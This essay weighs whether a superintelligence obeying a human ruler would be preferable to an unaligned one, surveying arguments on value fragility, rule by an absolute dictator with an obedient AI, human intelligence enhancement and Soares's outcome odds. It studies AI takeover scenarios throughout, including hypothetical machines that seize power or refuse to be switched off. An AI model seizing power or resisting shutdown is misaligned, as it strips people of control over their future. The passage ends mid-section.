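# Whether a human-controlled superintelligence is preferable to an unaligned one

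## What is being compared

A superintelligence is a system, or an enhanced mind, that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but writers on AI risk have argued for years about who, if anyone, should control it. Some hold that almost any human would use such power better than a machine with its own goals, since people share a psychology and mostly want recognisably human things. Others answer that a sadist or a fanatic with a superintelligence could cause something worse than the death of everyone, or that a machine's values might be no worse than those of whoever manages to seize power.

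"Alignment", the usual word for getting an AI to pursue the right goals, has two meanings. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition of superintelligence, a system that surpasses all humans in all domains, and describe the task as aligning it with human values so that it benefits society and does not harm it. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from a world where alignment is solved and AI "reliably does what its operators want". Such an AI could serve a hospital or a secret police force. The concern in the essay is that it would serve states that no longer need their citizens and so no longer answer to them.

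### Who or what is in control

A human-controlled superintelligence reliably does what its controller intends, whatever that is. The controller can be a lone autocrat, a company's board, a government or a voting public, so the number of people who share control can range from one to everybody. *The value of moral diversity*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, which studies the arrival of very advanced AI, treats that number as a variable whose best value lies somewhere between the extremes.

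Controllers also differ in character. They may be malevolent, meaning disposed to harm others or disregard their welfare. Psychologists study this disposition through the traits of psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism. They may also be ideological fanatics, who are absolutely certain of a doctrine, hate outsiders and are ready to use any means to advance it. A controller's current orders may not match their extrapolated values, which are what they would want if they learned more, thought longer and became more like the person they wish to be.

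An unaligned superintelligence pursues goals that no human controller chose and that humans cannot correct. Those goals may be far from human values or close to them. The stock example, the paperclip maximiser, has an alien goal and turns all resources, including human bodies, into something worthless to us. Another machine might care about happiness, friendship and art in nearly the right proportions and still refuse to let anyone switch it off. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, describes a case in between. His AI trains mostly on automated tasks such as software engineering, and develops drives for well-organised code and steady progress. It also develops some concern for people, from a smaller part of training that rewarded kindness. Davidson would expect it to waste large parts of the future but still create much that humans value.

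Takeover is the seizure of decisive and lasting power over the world, by an AI or by people using one. Some controllers would never need to seize power. An elected government, for example, might own the leading system. People fear that a takeover would lead to lock-in, where one set of values or rulers stays in power for an extremely long time. The opposite worry is value drift, where the values of a ruler, a line of successors or a society change in ways they would not have endorsed earlier.

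Human control of a superintelligence could also leave most people without power. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways for people to lose power. Domination is illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation deprives them of the means to build a flourishing life, such as food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement leaves humanity as a species without influence over the shape of civilisation. Bales counts a single dictator's whims as a form of human influence. So if one person commanded a superintelligence and everyone else obeyed, humanity would not be disenfranchised, though that person might dominate and incapacitate nearly everyone. Bales adds that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is a different case from a democracy losing it.

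The line between human and machine rule is also blurry. In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's note, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader pointed out that any human who takes over the world will observe, decide and act largely through AI, and that any AI that does so will have been designed and trained by humans and will have started out inside a human organisation.

### Enhanced people

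The superintelligence could also be a person. Some people who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build would rather raise human intelligence, for instance through genetic methods or brain implants, and leave the hardest problems to the smarter people who result. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) argues for this plan, called human intelligence amplification (HIA). The argument rests entirely on the intuition that empowering humans is good. According to tsvibt, empowered people get more of what they value, help their families and societies more, and invent new ways of empowering each other. tsvibt admits exceptions, such as the people who sell cigarettes and leaded petrol, but does not think they overturn the rule.

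The sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects the objections and is more exact about what the plan would change. It has in mind gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to take an average person to genius. It leaves out kindness, agreeableness, emotional regulation and conscientiousness. It also assumes open access, on the grounds that reserving enhancement for the morally good is largely infeasible and ethically fraught. So the plan relies on the motives people already have: nobody screens the recipients for goodness, and the procedure adds none. If ordinary human motives are a poor guide for great power, that is a serious problem for the plan, and it grows with each further gain in ability. (Fifty IQ points do not make a superintelligence. Several rounds of enhancement might.)

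A separate worry is that those motives might not survive. The sequel warns that society may be worse at instilling values and ethics in people far outside the normal range, and compares intelligence without wisdom to an adult's strength with a three-year-old's self-control. A comment on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* adds that it is not obvious how to scale up any intelligence, whether a brain or a program, while keeping its preferences fixed. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more hopeful. It argues that because people can inspect their own minds, an individual can steer their own value drift better than a laboratory can steer an AI's, and that self-understanding should improve with intelligence. It concedes, however, that people don't typically try. The claim is also untested, since nobody yet has a greatly enhanced mind.

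The plan differs from rule by a single person in that tsvibt wants enhancement to be widely available, because a stronger majority can better restrain the few who break its moral rules. An argument about one human with absolute power therefore does not directly apply to millions of cleverer people who can check one another.

### A scale for outcomes

Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, rank possible futures on a seven-step scale. Each step describes what happens to all the space that Earth's descendants could reach before meeting the cosmic horizon or the defended borders of an alien civilisation.

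| Step | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future realises at least 95% of its potential value. |
| Weak Utopia | It loses 5% or more, but is at least as good as filling reachable space with splendid, merely human civilisations, where lives have more guardrails, follow more satisfying courses and meet far fewer pointless misfortunes. |
| Pretty Good | It falls short of Weak Utopia, but is at least as good as filling reachable space with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. |
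| Conscious Meh | It falls short of Pretty Good but is no worse than empty space, and contains a lot of conscious experience. |
| Unconscious Meh | It lies in the same range as Conscious Meh, with little or no conscious experience. |
| Weak Dystopia | It is worse than empty space, but not close to the worst possible. |
| Strong Dystopia | It is about as bad as physics allows. |

The paperclip maximiser's future belongs under Unconscious Meh because the scale's dividing line is empty space, and paperclips are no worse than empty space. Everyone now alive dies in this outcome, but the scale measures the whole reachable future, in which the deaths on one planet count for little.

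The Weak Dystopia step covers a very wide range, from futures slightly worse than nothing to futures of immense cruelty. A sadistic ruler's empire would probably fall somewhere in that range, but the label is too broad to show where, and much of the disagreement over human control is about that placement. Soares and Bensinger also let users of the scale decide what "value" means.

Soares has given rough odds for each step for several scenarios, which matter to the case for preferring any human to an unaligned machine. But his scenario for humans with superintelligence is much narrower than human control. It supposes that people have solved every problem of aiming the system at what they would ideally want, so it does not cover a dictator who gets exactly what he asks for.

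### Three comparisons

People who seem to disagree about human and machine rule are sometimes answering different questions. One reader of Davidson's note on LessWrong observed that people tend to ask what it would take for the future to go really well, and find that the answer probably involves human control. The reader argued that someone deciding whether to work on alignment at all should instead compare the average world with human-controlled AI to the average world that an AI controls. The reader did not know which was better, and was not confident that even control by the US government would be good.

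A reply in the same discussion argued that alignment research changes the outcome only where alignment could either succeed or fail narrowly, so the comparison should be between a world where it barely succeeds and one where it barely fails. An AI that is barely misaligned is more likely than most unaligned AIs to have kept some human values, which makes the difference between the two worlds smaller. But the reply added that someone might work on alignment to give an AI better values even if it does end up in charge, and that work is useful in the worlds AI rules.

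Davidson conditions on takeover, meaning he compares only the humans and AIs that would seize power. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better, on average, than a randomly chosen person. But we know roughly how human values are spread and far less about what an AI's values will be, so the range of possible AI values is wider. If bad values lead a mind to seize power, the AIs that seize it may be worse than the humans who do, even if AIs are better on average.

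Davidson then partly retracts this argument. He thinks that whether a mind seizes power depends more on its willingness to cooperate and to respect law and property than on how good its long-term goals are. If so, an AI takeover would be strong evidence that training for cooperation had failed, but only moderate evidence that the AI had bad values. Selection also affects the human case, because a person who seizes the world for himself and a few friends is likely to be self-obsessed and have little conscience.

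Another LessWrong commenter rejected the inference about AI, arguing that any AI capable of takeover will almost certainly have misaligned goals already. We would therefore learn almost nothing new about its goals from a takeover, only that alignment was hard and that companies had raced ahead anyway. If that is right, an AI that seizes power is about as bad as we should have expected beforehand, and selection makes only the human side of the comparison worse.

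An example with invented numbers shows how the answers can differ. Empty space scores 0. There are ten equally likely human controllers: eight come to power lawfully and produce futures worth 50 each, and two seize power and produce futures worth −50 each, so the human average is 30. There are also ten equally likely unaligned AIs, all of which seize power: seven fill space with paperclips, worth 0, and three are near misses, worth 30 each, so the AI average is 9.

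On average, human control is better than an unaligned AI, by 30 to 9. If alignment barely fails, we get a near miss worth 30, the same as the average human controller we get if it barely succeeds. Among those who seize power, the AI is better than the human, by 9 to −50. If the two human usurpers are instead selfish but not cruel, and their futures are worth 10, the human average rises to 42 and human control is better in all three comparisons, though only by 10 to 9 among those who seize power.

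### Better in what sense

"Preferable" also has more than one meaning. It can mean better for people now alive, in which case a paperclip maximiser is a catastrophe and a vain autocrat who keeps everyone fed is far better. It can mean better in total welfare, counting everyone who will ever live. By that measure, if the same autocrat leaves the rest of the reachable universe idle, his future may be only slightly better than the paperclip maximiser's. It can also mean less likely to contain suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history, a risk known as an s-risk. By this standard the paperclip maximiser does rather well, provided it creates no minds that suffer, because it leaves nobody alive to be hurt.

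Readers of Davidson's note disagreed along these lines. One wrote that extinction by AI can be preferable to rule by humans who are willing to inflict severe suffering. Another held that, eternal torture aside, almost nothing is as bad as extinction, because extinction is permanent and a terrible regime may still give way to a better one. The two could agree about what a given ruler would do and how likely he was to fall, and still disagree about whether he was preferable to an unaligned superintelligence.

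## The case for preferring any human to an unaligned machine

The argument for human control comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his colleague there, Nate Soares. They hold that human values have many parts, and that a mind lacking even one may build a future with nothing good in it. People get nearly all of these parts from a shared evolved design. A machine lacks that design, so it would take a remarkable coincidence for it to reach the same values some other way. A human chosen at random would therefore aim for a future much closer to a good one than an unaligned machine would.

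Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about humanity in general, mostly to explain why advanced AI is dangerous. The conclusion that even a dictator would do better than an unaligned AI adds a step to their argument.

### Values with many parts

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human morals in detail and the standards people use to revise them. He supports this by imagining minds that have every human value but one.

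A mind without boredom would find the best possible experience and replay it forever, everywhere it could reach. Another mind might want the right feelings but not care whether they matched anything real. It would feel that it had made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without doing any of these things. A machine that didn't value experience itself might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky doesn't know whether such a machine is possible, since consciousness still confuses him. He thinks more than one such omission would be this bad, but not every one.

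*Complexity of value*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes two claims about human values. The first, complexity, is that a few simple rules can't sum up what people care about. Human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that the shortest computer program that could specify them is long. The second, fragility, is that leaving out even a small part of the rules could lead to a result most people would find unacceptable. The entry compares this to dialing nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't reach someone who is 90% like your friend.

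Something can be complex without being fragile. A photograph takes millions of numbers to store, but it still looks like the same photograph if a few hundred of them are wrong. So the length of the list of human values doesn't show that those values are fragile, and the case for fragility has to rest on examples like the mind without boredom.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, considers a model in which the value of a future is the product of several factors, which would make value fragile. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on all five has 59% of the possible value, while one that scores 1 on four and 0 on the last has none. If we averaged the scores instead, the second future would have 80%. How much value a future loses by lacking one factor therefore depends on whether the factors are multiplied or added, and people's intuitions about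 this differ. Most would call an eternity of one repeated moment a terrible waste, but some would still think it better than nothing if the moment were happy enough.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence need not find endless repetition pointless, because human boredom is one particular algorithm that evolution happened to produce. An efficient agent explores only while the search is likely to turn up something better, then sticks with the best option it has found. People, by contrast, keep wanting novelty for its own sake. A superintelligence could know this about us and still have no reason to want the same.

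Others object that insisting on human values at all is provincial. Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could never understand, but that the wish for such a galaxy is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximiser does not have. If no mind with power over the future wants variety and wonder, he sees no reason to expect them.

### A shared design

The claim that people share most of their values starts from genetics. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, asked how there could be a single human nature when every person is genetically unique. They argued that complex adaptations need many genes working together, and sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes in every generation. If the necessary genes varied much from person to person, a child would hardly ever inherit the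 full set, and the adaptation wouldn't work. Selection therefore pushes the working parts towards uniformity, and the remaining genetic differences are mostly of degree, within mechanisms that everyone has. Tooby and Cosmides attributed most inherited variation in personality to random mutation, or to a side effect of the chemical differences between people that help defend against disease.

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky imagines an adaptation that needs six genes, each carried independently by 10% of the population. Only one person in a million would have all six, which is too rare for selection to favour the complete adaptation. A complex adaptation therefore has to evolve gene by gene, with each new gene relying on others that are already nearly universal. This is why all birds have wings, even though their feathers vary in smoothness.

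Yudkowsky expects all humans to have the same basic equipment, except for differences between men and women where selection pulled the sexes in opposite directions. He cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which are found in every known culture and include telling stories, making promises, keeping secrets and feeling sexual jealousy. He concludes that we must all be "very nearly clones". Even two people who hate each other's politics have similar minds compared with the whole range of minds that could exist.

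This is a good argument about mental machinery, but much of what a ruler does with power depends on other things. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish innate psychology, the mechanisms people share, from manifest psychology, the traits and behaviour those mechanisms produce in particular circumstances. Just as diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, the setting can determine whether the same human design produces a gentle doctor or a torturer. Universal traits also need not be kind, and Brown's list of them includes sexual jealousy. Adaptations spread because they helped our ancestors reproduce, which Tooby and Cosmides stress is a very different standard from happiness or social harmony.

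One reader of Yudkowsky's essay also objected that the variation between people is still enormous from a human point of view, and that whatever everyone shares can't settle a moral dispute, because both sides already have it. Another suggested that many uncommon personality types persist because a type can do well while it is rare. A cheat, for instance, prospers among trusting people until there are too many cheats. If ruthlessness works like this, evolution could keep a small number of ruthless people in the population indefinitely.

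The genetic argument also leaves out ideas. When a reader asked in the discussion whether it covered them, the person who replied conceded that it doesn't, since people can change many parts of an idea or invention at once. A doctrine can therefore be as intricate as an eye and have only a hundred believers. A fanatic with an ordinary brain may want a future that almost nobody else could bear. Genetics can't replace surveys and cross-cultural studies for finding out how far people's values agree in practice.

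### Accidents of kindness

Soares thinks human kindness depended on a series of accidents and doesn't follow from intelligence alone. Our ancestors needed help from people outside their families. They weren't clever enough to calculate what each favour was worth to their genes, so they evolved a rough, general goodwill. Then they developed too quickly for natural selection to limit this goodwill to cases where it helped spread their genes. On this account, empathy also began as a shortcut, because you can predict a neighbour whose brain works like yours by imagining yourself in the same position.

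An AI gets its drives from training, in which a company adjusts the system to perform well on tasks chosen to make it more capable. Soares thinks the resulting drives are less likely to resemble human values than those evolution would produce on another planet. He doesn't believe a developer could fix this by rewarding competing AIs for surviving and multiplying. In his view, the machines would still differ from animals in their basic construction, and the developer would get many details of the contest wrong.

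A critic on LessWrong objected that knowing which accidents made humans kind gives us little evidence of how many other routes lead to kindness. He noted that the one intelligent species we have seen is at least slightly kind, and argued that an AI with the resources of whole galaxies would need only a trace of concern to leave people a planet. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. Soares replied that a trace of concern might not take a form we would like, since a mind can wreck weaker creatures while trying to help them.

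Each side is generalising from a single case, and neither can say how common kindness is among possible minds. The disagreement matters less here than it seems, because an AI that spares humanity but spends everything else on something worthless still loses nearly all of the future's value, even if it is far better for people now alive. A more serious problem for the argument is that present AI systems learn from a huge amount of human writing, which gives them a possible route to human values that doesn't depend on genes. Davidson's case for AI values relies on this kind of training.

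### Soares's odds

Soares has given what he calls off-the-cuff odds for some of these judgements, using the seven-step scale. The table shows them as percentages. Both columns describe a humanity that never builds superintelligence or greatly raises its own intelligence. The left column assumes that humans keep control of the space they could reach, while the right column allows that they might lose it.

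| Step | Humans keep control | Humans may lose control to aliens or alien-built AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 14% | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty Good | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious Meh | 7% | 15% |
| Unconscious Meh | 7% | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | 1% | 3% |
| Strong Dystopia | about 0% | about 0% |

For the right column, Soares assumes a 50% chance that an evolved alien species eventually overpowers humanity, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that humans keep control. Human control accounts for about nine-tenths of the combined chance of a Weak or Strong Utopia, so Soares expects very few outcomes that good from aliens or misaligned machines.

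He is even more pessimistic about an AI that humans build and fail to align. He expects it to fill space with some simple, worthless structure, which falls under Unconscious Meh. He is also about 90% confident that, among hundreds of superintelligent AIs produced at random, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious. He ranks humanity's extrapolated values first, then ordinary humans without superintelligence, then the extrapolated values of a random alien species, and misaligned AI last. He guesses that each step down loses a large share of the value.

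His top scenario in that ranking is "ASI-boosted humans" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), where people have already solved the whole problem of aiming the system. The future goes extremely well in this scenario almost by definition, so we can't infer anything from it about a ruler whose superintelligence simply follows his orders.

The left column of the table looks closer to ordinary people, but it doesn't describe such a ruler either, because nobody in that scenario has a superintelligence. Soares's optimism about it also depends on his assumption that groups can always leave a decaying society and try a new way of living somewhere else in space. Without that freedom, he sees a big chance that humanity gets stuck in a bad state. A controller with a superintelligence could stop anyone from leaving, so the 82% he gives to the two utopias doesn't carry over to life under that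 controller.

### Would a ruler keep other people alive?

The human inheritance might at least guarantee that a human ruler would want other humans around. Readers argued about this at length in response to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One claimed that almost no competent human has human extinction as a goal, whereas an AI that takes over could have any number of goals that lead to it.

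Another reader replied that history can't support this, since no human has ever had that much power. Conquerors treated some people well because they needed them. Hitler protected his inner circle while he pursued genocide against other groups, but he depended on the cooperation of the people he spared. The reader found it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI or whatever else he preferred. The reader added that conquerors are often merely indifferent to human life, as a paperclip maximiser would be.

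The first reader argued from psychology that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want concerns other people. Whether they want unconditional love or want everyone to cower, they need other people to exist. The reader was not claiming that people are altruistic, and only guessed that AI imitations of people wouldn't satisfy them.

A ruler's need for other people is a weak form of safety for them. As the sceptic noted, he can get what he wants from them by terror, and dictators commonly do. He also needs very few people. A court of a few thousand would meet most of one person's need for love, rivalry and applause, and that need would not protect the other eight billion.

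The sceptic also predicted that people will find AIs just as satisfying as human company. Developers could train an AI to be funnier, braver, friendlier or more attractive than any human, which would give an uncaring dictator a motive to replace his companions as well. The first reader conceded, "You could be right", and saw hints of this in how people already relate to chatbots, but still guessed that most people would prefer humans if they had the option. Both were predicting a choice nobody has yet faced. The concession still matters because, if machines can meet a ruler's need for company, other people survive only if the ruler cares about them or has some other reason to keep them.

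Other readers argued that a human dictator has reasons to cooperate because he has to sleep, grows old and has one body that someone can harm. The reply was that a superintelligence might remove all these limits, which have restrained every tyrant so far. A ruler with powerful AI might need no sleep in practice, might stop ageing and would have extraordinary protection from assassins.

### Enhanced people as controllers

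The argument from a shared design should work best for an enhanced person, who starts with the whole human design. How much of it they keep depends on the method of enhancement. Yudkowsky thinks Einstein had nearly the same brain design as everyone else, with perhaps a dozen fairly common gene variants that happened to work well together. Parents who selected embryos for many such variants would stay within the shared design. An engineer who rewires a brain or connects it to an AI can change many parts at once, which evolution cannot do, so the genetic argument gives no assurance about the result. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* wondered whether someone who ruled through a brain implant and an AI would end up with good, bad or simply alien goals.

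If value is fragile, heavily altering a mind is especially risky. Yudkowsky warns that a mind that loses a value may no longer want it back. Someone who lost their sympathy through an enhancement might regard the loss as an improvement.

Even if the procedure works as intended and changes only intelligence, technical ability may grow much faster than moral understanding. An engineer who is wrong about a reactor finds out when it fails, but a ruler who is wrong about what makes a life worth living may never find out, particularly if people are afraid to tell him. Soares has made a similar point about giving people power before wisdom, noting that plenty of teenagers hold foolish philosophies and some might commit to them permanently if they could.

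Supporters of enhancement can reply that intelligence helps with moral questions too. A more intelligent person can foresee more of a policy's consequences and spot more contradictions in their own principles. That should help someone who already wants to do right, but it does much less for someone who feels no concern for strangers, because reasoning about how to get what he wants won't make him care about them. Enhanced people therefore look better than a machine with alien goals if they start out decent and the procedure doesn't change their motives.

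### From most people to any person

Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile is a problem for the view that any human controller would be good enough. If small differences in values can destroy most of the future's worth, then small differences between people's values can too. Someone who cares greatly about freedom and someone who cares mostly about pleasure might each regard the other's perfect universe as an almost total loss. But if such differences do little harm, value is less fragile than Yudkowsky claims, and an AI that is only slightly misaligned might also produce a good future.

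A defender can reply that people seldom differ on the values that matter most. Hardly anyone wants a universe that repeats one moment forever, or one with no conscious beings in it. This is plausible, and it explains why an ordinary person would be far safer than a machine with a random goal. But some people do seem to lack concern for others. Yudkowsky's own account of genetics allows for this, since he accepts that a single mutation can disable a whole adaptation. A ruler without sympathy might have every other human value and still leave everyone else with nothing.

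A human in control of a superintelligence would be worse than a paperclip maximiser in total welfare only if he created more suffering than good. The argument from fragility deals with how minds lose value, but it doesn't explain why a mind with recognisably human motives would avoid creating more suffering than good.

Soares saw this difficulty when he compared aliens with AI. A mind whose goals overlap with ours, he noted, is more likely to care about what we care about, and so more likely to make those things either very good or very bad. An alien with no interest in pain would not try to cause it. He guessed that overlap helps on balance, but acknowledged that humans are a precedent for sadism. People's goals overlap far more with one another's than any alien's would with ours, so the same reasoning applies even more strongly to a human ruler.

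The claim that a future can fail through one missing value still holds after these objections, though nobody has shown how many values are like that. The claim that human minds share a design also holds, and that design gives an ordinary person a real advantage over a machine that has learned nothing from us. The premise that the machine lacks this inheritance is weaker now that developers train AI on human writing. Together these claims support choosing a typical person over a paperclip maximiser. They don't support choosing every person over one, because they set no limit on how much suffering a human ruler would cause.

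## The case that a ruler with unlimited means would be generous

Seth Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, claims that one person with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would probably create a good future, and quite possibly an excellent one. Herd argues that this ruler would give up almost nothing by being generous and, since nobody could threaten him, would have no reason to terrorise anyone. Herd also thinks that so much security would make the ruler a better person over time. A good outcome would therefore require only that the ruler have slightly more goodwill than ill will towards others. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain control.

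Herd admits that these are guesses and that he found almost nobody who had analysed the question closely. He calls a future "good" if its inhabitants and many of the most thoughtful people alive today would approve of it on the whole.

The essay grew out of a debate with a LessWrong writer called cousin_it, which the two published as *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* They privately exchanged about ten rounds of drafts over a month, each revising his statement to answer the other's, and still disagreed at the end. cousin_it thinks subjects have usually fared worse under rulers with more absolute power, and he expects the same under a ruler with AI.

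### Generosity that costs almost nothing

Herd illustrates the first step with Russian nobles in the last decades of serfdom. They could have eased their serfs' lives by lowering dues and demanding less forced labour, but they would have paid for it out of their own income. He thinks they put a little weight on the serfs' welfare, though too little to pay that price. A ruler with a superintelligence could tell it to make everyone wealthier than a king and would hardly notice the expense. (Herd says that all he knows about the period came from asking two AI models, Fable and Sol, so the example explains his idea better than it supports it.)

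Suppose a policy brings the subjects a benefit *b* and costs the ruler *c*, and he values each unit of their welfare at *w* units of his own. He adopts the policy if *w* × *b* is greater than *c*. A noble with a *w* of 0.01 won't give up 5 units of income to bring his serfs 100 units of benefit, because that benefit is worth only 1 unit to him. If the cost falls to 0.001 units, he will. As the cost approaches zero, any *w* above zero becomes enough.

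The Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars. A ruler who kept 99.9% of them would still leave 100 million for everyone else, or one for every eighty people now alive.

cousin_it doubts that people have enough natural goodness for this, and points to the many homeless people whom society could easily house but doesn't. But helping the homeless costs today's taxpayers something, so their failure to do it shows only that *w* is small. Herd needs it only to be positive. A better version of the objection is that people also neglect kindnesses that cost them nothing, because they are thinking about something else. The ruler has to care enough to give the order.

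The argument also depends on having a single ruler. cousin_it points out that competition can use up any amount of resources, and that a ruler who spends freely on his subjects may lose to one who doesn't. Herd replies that even 1% of a rapidly growing economy would make people better off than they have ever been. This reply assumes that rivals can spare the 1%, which they could not safely do if a small difference in spending decided who conquers whom.

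### Cruelty without a motive

Herd attributes most of the suffering under past dictators to incompetence, ignorance and greed. He gives the example of a Soviet party chief who assured Khrushchev that his region could triple its meat production. The region then slaughtered so many animals that it crippled production in later years. Leopold II brutalised the Congo for its rubber. Many monarchs also knew that if they fell, their enemies might torture and kill them and their families. A ruler with a superintelligence would have good forecasts, no need for anyone's labour and no fear of revolt, so how he treated people would depend entirely on what he wanted.

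cousin_it uses Leopold to argue the opposite. The king was good to the Belgians while he was horrible to the Congolese, so cousin_it concludes that treatment depends mostly on how much more power the ruler has than his subjects. The comparison is useful because it involves one man with one character. But Leopold also had a financial motive in the Congo, so his case can't tell us whether unchecked power would have been enough without the rubber.

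cousin_it's next example has no need for labour in it. The early United States didn't need the Native Americans for anything, and it still destroyed them. Herd would answer that the settlers wanted land, which a ruler with whole galaxies has no need to take. cousin_it then imagines a ruler so rich that he can easily set some territory aside for his favourite creatures, and asks why those should be us. The ruler could design new creatures, or keep a few people and discard the rest. This is a stronger objection, because it doesn't require the ruler to be greedy, frightened or even unkind. He might care about living things in general and still see little reason to keep the imperfect ones he inherited.

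A reader of Herd's essay called its evidence "wishful thinking". The reader argued that Herd had shown only that powerful people hurt others whenever they gain a little by it, and that this is what people ordinarily mean by evil. Herd replied that he was describing a world in which profit no longer matters, and that people with weak principles are not usually sadists.

The reader is judging the ruler's character and Herd is predicting his behaviour, so both could be right. Someone who would steal if he were poor may never steal once he is rich. But a superintelligence that abolished poverty and danger would still leave the ruler with lust, vanity and boredom. Herd himself thinks the sexual exploitation of serfs was probably not rare, and that the motive was mostly sexual, not sadistic. A ruler could do the same to people who can't refuse him. In the debate's comments, Herd says that an emperor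 who wasn't highly sadistic would prefer partners who liked and respected him. Perhaps he would, but many powerful men who were not sadists have accepted partners who didn't like or respect them.

### Goodwill and ill will

If a ruler gives up almost nothing by being either generous or cruel, a lot depends on whether his empathy outweighs his sadism. Herd calls a person "basically good" if they wish others well more than they wish them ill, and he thinks the vast majority of people meet this standard, including most psychopaths. In a comment on the debate, he guesses that people who are sadistic towards most sentient beings make up less than 1% of humanity, though he accepts that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power.

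*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) makes a similar case for a specific ruler. Putin's CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, means his extrapolated values. Its author thinks that autocrats do much of their evil to stay in power, and that the struggle to reach the top selects far more for competence than for cruelty. He guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil. He accepts that some rulers might torture their enemies forever, but they would have to keep creating huge numbers of new victims to outweigh the good in a flourishing universe, and he thinks very few people want that.

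This only partly supports Herd, because the Putin in the essay has already become wiser and learned any fact he wanted to know, while a real ruler would be giving orders from the first day.

The empathy-sadism balance is weak because it treats a person's attitude to everyone else as a single quantity. tetraspace's *Alignment to Evil* warns that an authoritarian who understands what a superintelligence can do will seize the project that builds it and use it for his own goals. One commenter replied that even a tiny interest in other people's well-being could produce a great deal of it. Another answered that a tiny interest in their suffering could likewise produce a great deal of suffering, and that people readily feel empathy for those inside their moral circle and cruelty towards those outside it. A ruler who wished 95% of humanity well and the other 5% ill would have a strongly positive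 balance overall, but he would also want 400 million people to suffer and could easily make that happen.

tetraspace also reports being startled that a tenth of people claim they want to create a hell with eternal suffering. A reader suspected that many of them were joking at the researchers' expense, since the figure was the same in the United States, Britain and Pakistan. That is a reasonable doubt about the survey. But history has enough examples of rulers who loved their own people and persecuted others that the objection can do without it.

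Even if Herd's estimates are right, they don't establish that human rule is good on average. Herd says that the risks are "in the tails and not the average", but a bad enough tail lowers the average. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and the only alternative is a horrible one. If the horrible future has a 1% chance, the expected value is negative when that future is worse than −9,900. If it has a 10% chance, the threshold is −900.

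### Comfort without freedom

A ruler with unlimited means could give people food, medicine and housing without losing anything he wants. Freedom may be different, because a ruler who enjoys making decisions for people would have to stop doing so if he let them decide for themselves, and no amount of wealth would change that. If he kept making their decisions, his subjects would, in Bales's terms, escape incapacitation, since they would have everything they needed for a decent life, but he would still dominate them.

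One risk Herd lists is that a ruler might want adulation and see interfering with people or cultures as a minor flaw in an otherwise perfect world. He doubts that many rulers would use mind control to get it, because it seems obviously evil and forced admiration is less satisfying. Milder methods trouble him less. A reader suggested that a dictator would shape culture to protect his reputation. Herd answered that the easiest way to be admired is to give people what they want. He added that the ruler could have the AI make everyone think highly of him, and that this needn't be very harmful in itself.

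A kind ruler could be just as controlling. cousin_it imagines one who sincerely wants to help and so imposes conversion therapy on gay people or tries to create a New Soviet Man. Another commenter suggested that good people would never allow torture, but would provide "incentives" for bad people to reform, and would say that anyone who suffered under those incentives had chosen to suffer. Herd replied that the incentives needn't be negative, since people could simply enjoy life more as they behaved better. The commenter took this reply as proof of how easily a well-meaning person rewords control to make it sound kind. Herd had also said that he wasn't sure anyone should design incentives to change people at all, but a ruler might not share that doubt.

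A ruler who enjoys domination for its own sake is a harder case. Herd treats the desire for dominance as mostly separate from goodwill, so someone could pass Herd's test and still want everyone to obey them. A commenter on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argued that plenty of people get something from terrorising others that they can't get from being admired. A ruler who wants to be feared can't satisfy that wish and also treat his victims well, however rich he is.

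The essay's author expects such a ruler to want only a limited number of people to terrorise, and thinks that a mind built purely to admire him or lose to him might not be able to suffer. Another reader wondered whether a sadist could get the feeling of power from the AI without any victims. The author doubted that most people would choose an artificial feeling over the real thing. If he is right, some tyrants will insist on real victims.

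How bad this is overall depends on whether a free civilisation fills the rest of space, since the ruler's victims may then be a tiny minority. The commenter thought a selfish ruler might instead store nearly all the resources within reach to prolong his own life, and keep alive only the people around him. They would live and die at his whim, with no flourishing civilisation elsewhere to make up for it. The author replied that most people want children, and want their children to have children, which would fill the cosmos in time. But a ruler who wants descendants may not want them to be free of him. The commenter still rated Putin in command of advanced AI as worse than extinction.

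### Whether a ruler would improve

Herd expects the long-term outcome to depend less on a ruler's initial values than on decades or centuries of reflection. He argues that "secure power probably purifies", because circumstances shape character and people who are happy and fulfilled almost never abuse those in their power. He thinks danger and competition made past rulers worse, and that absolute security would have the opposite effect.

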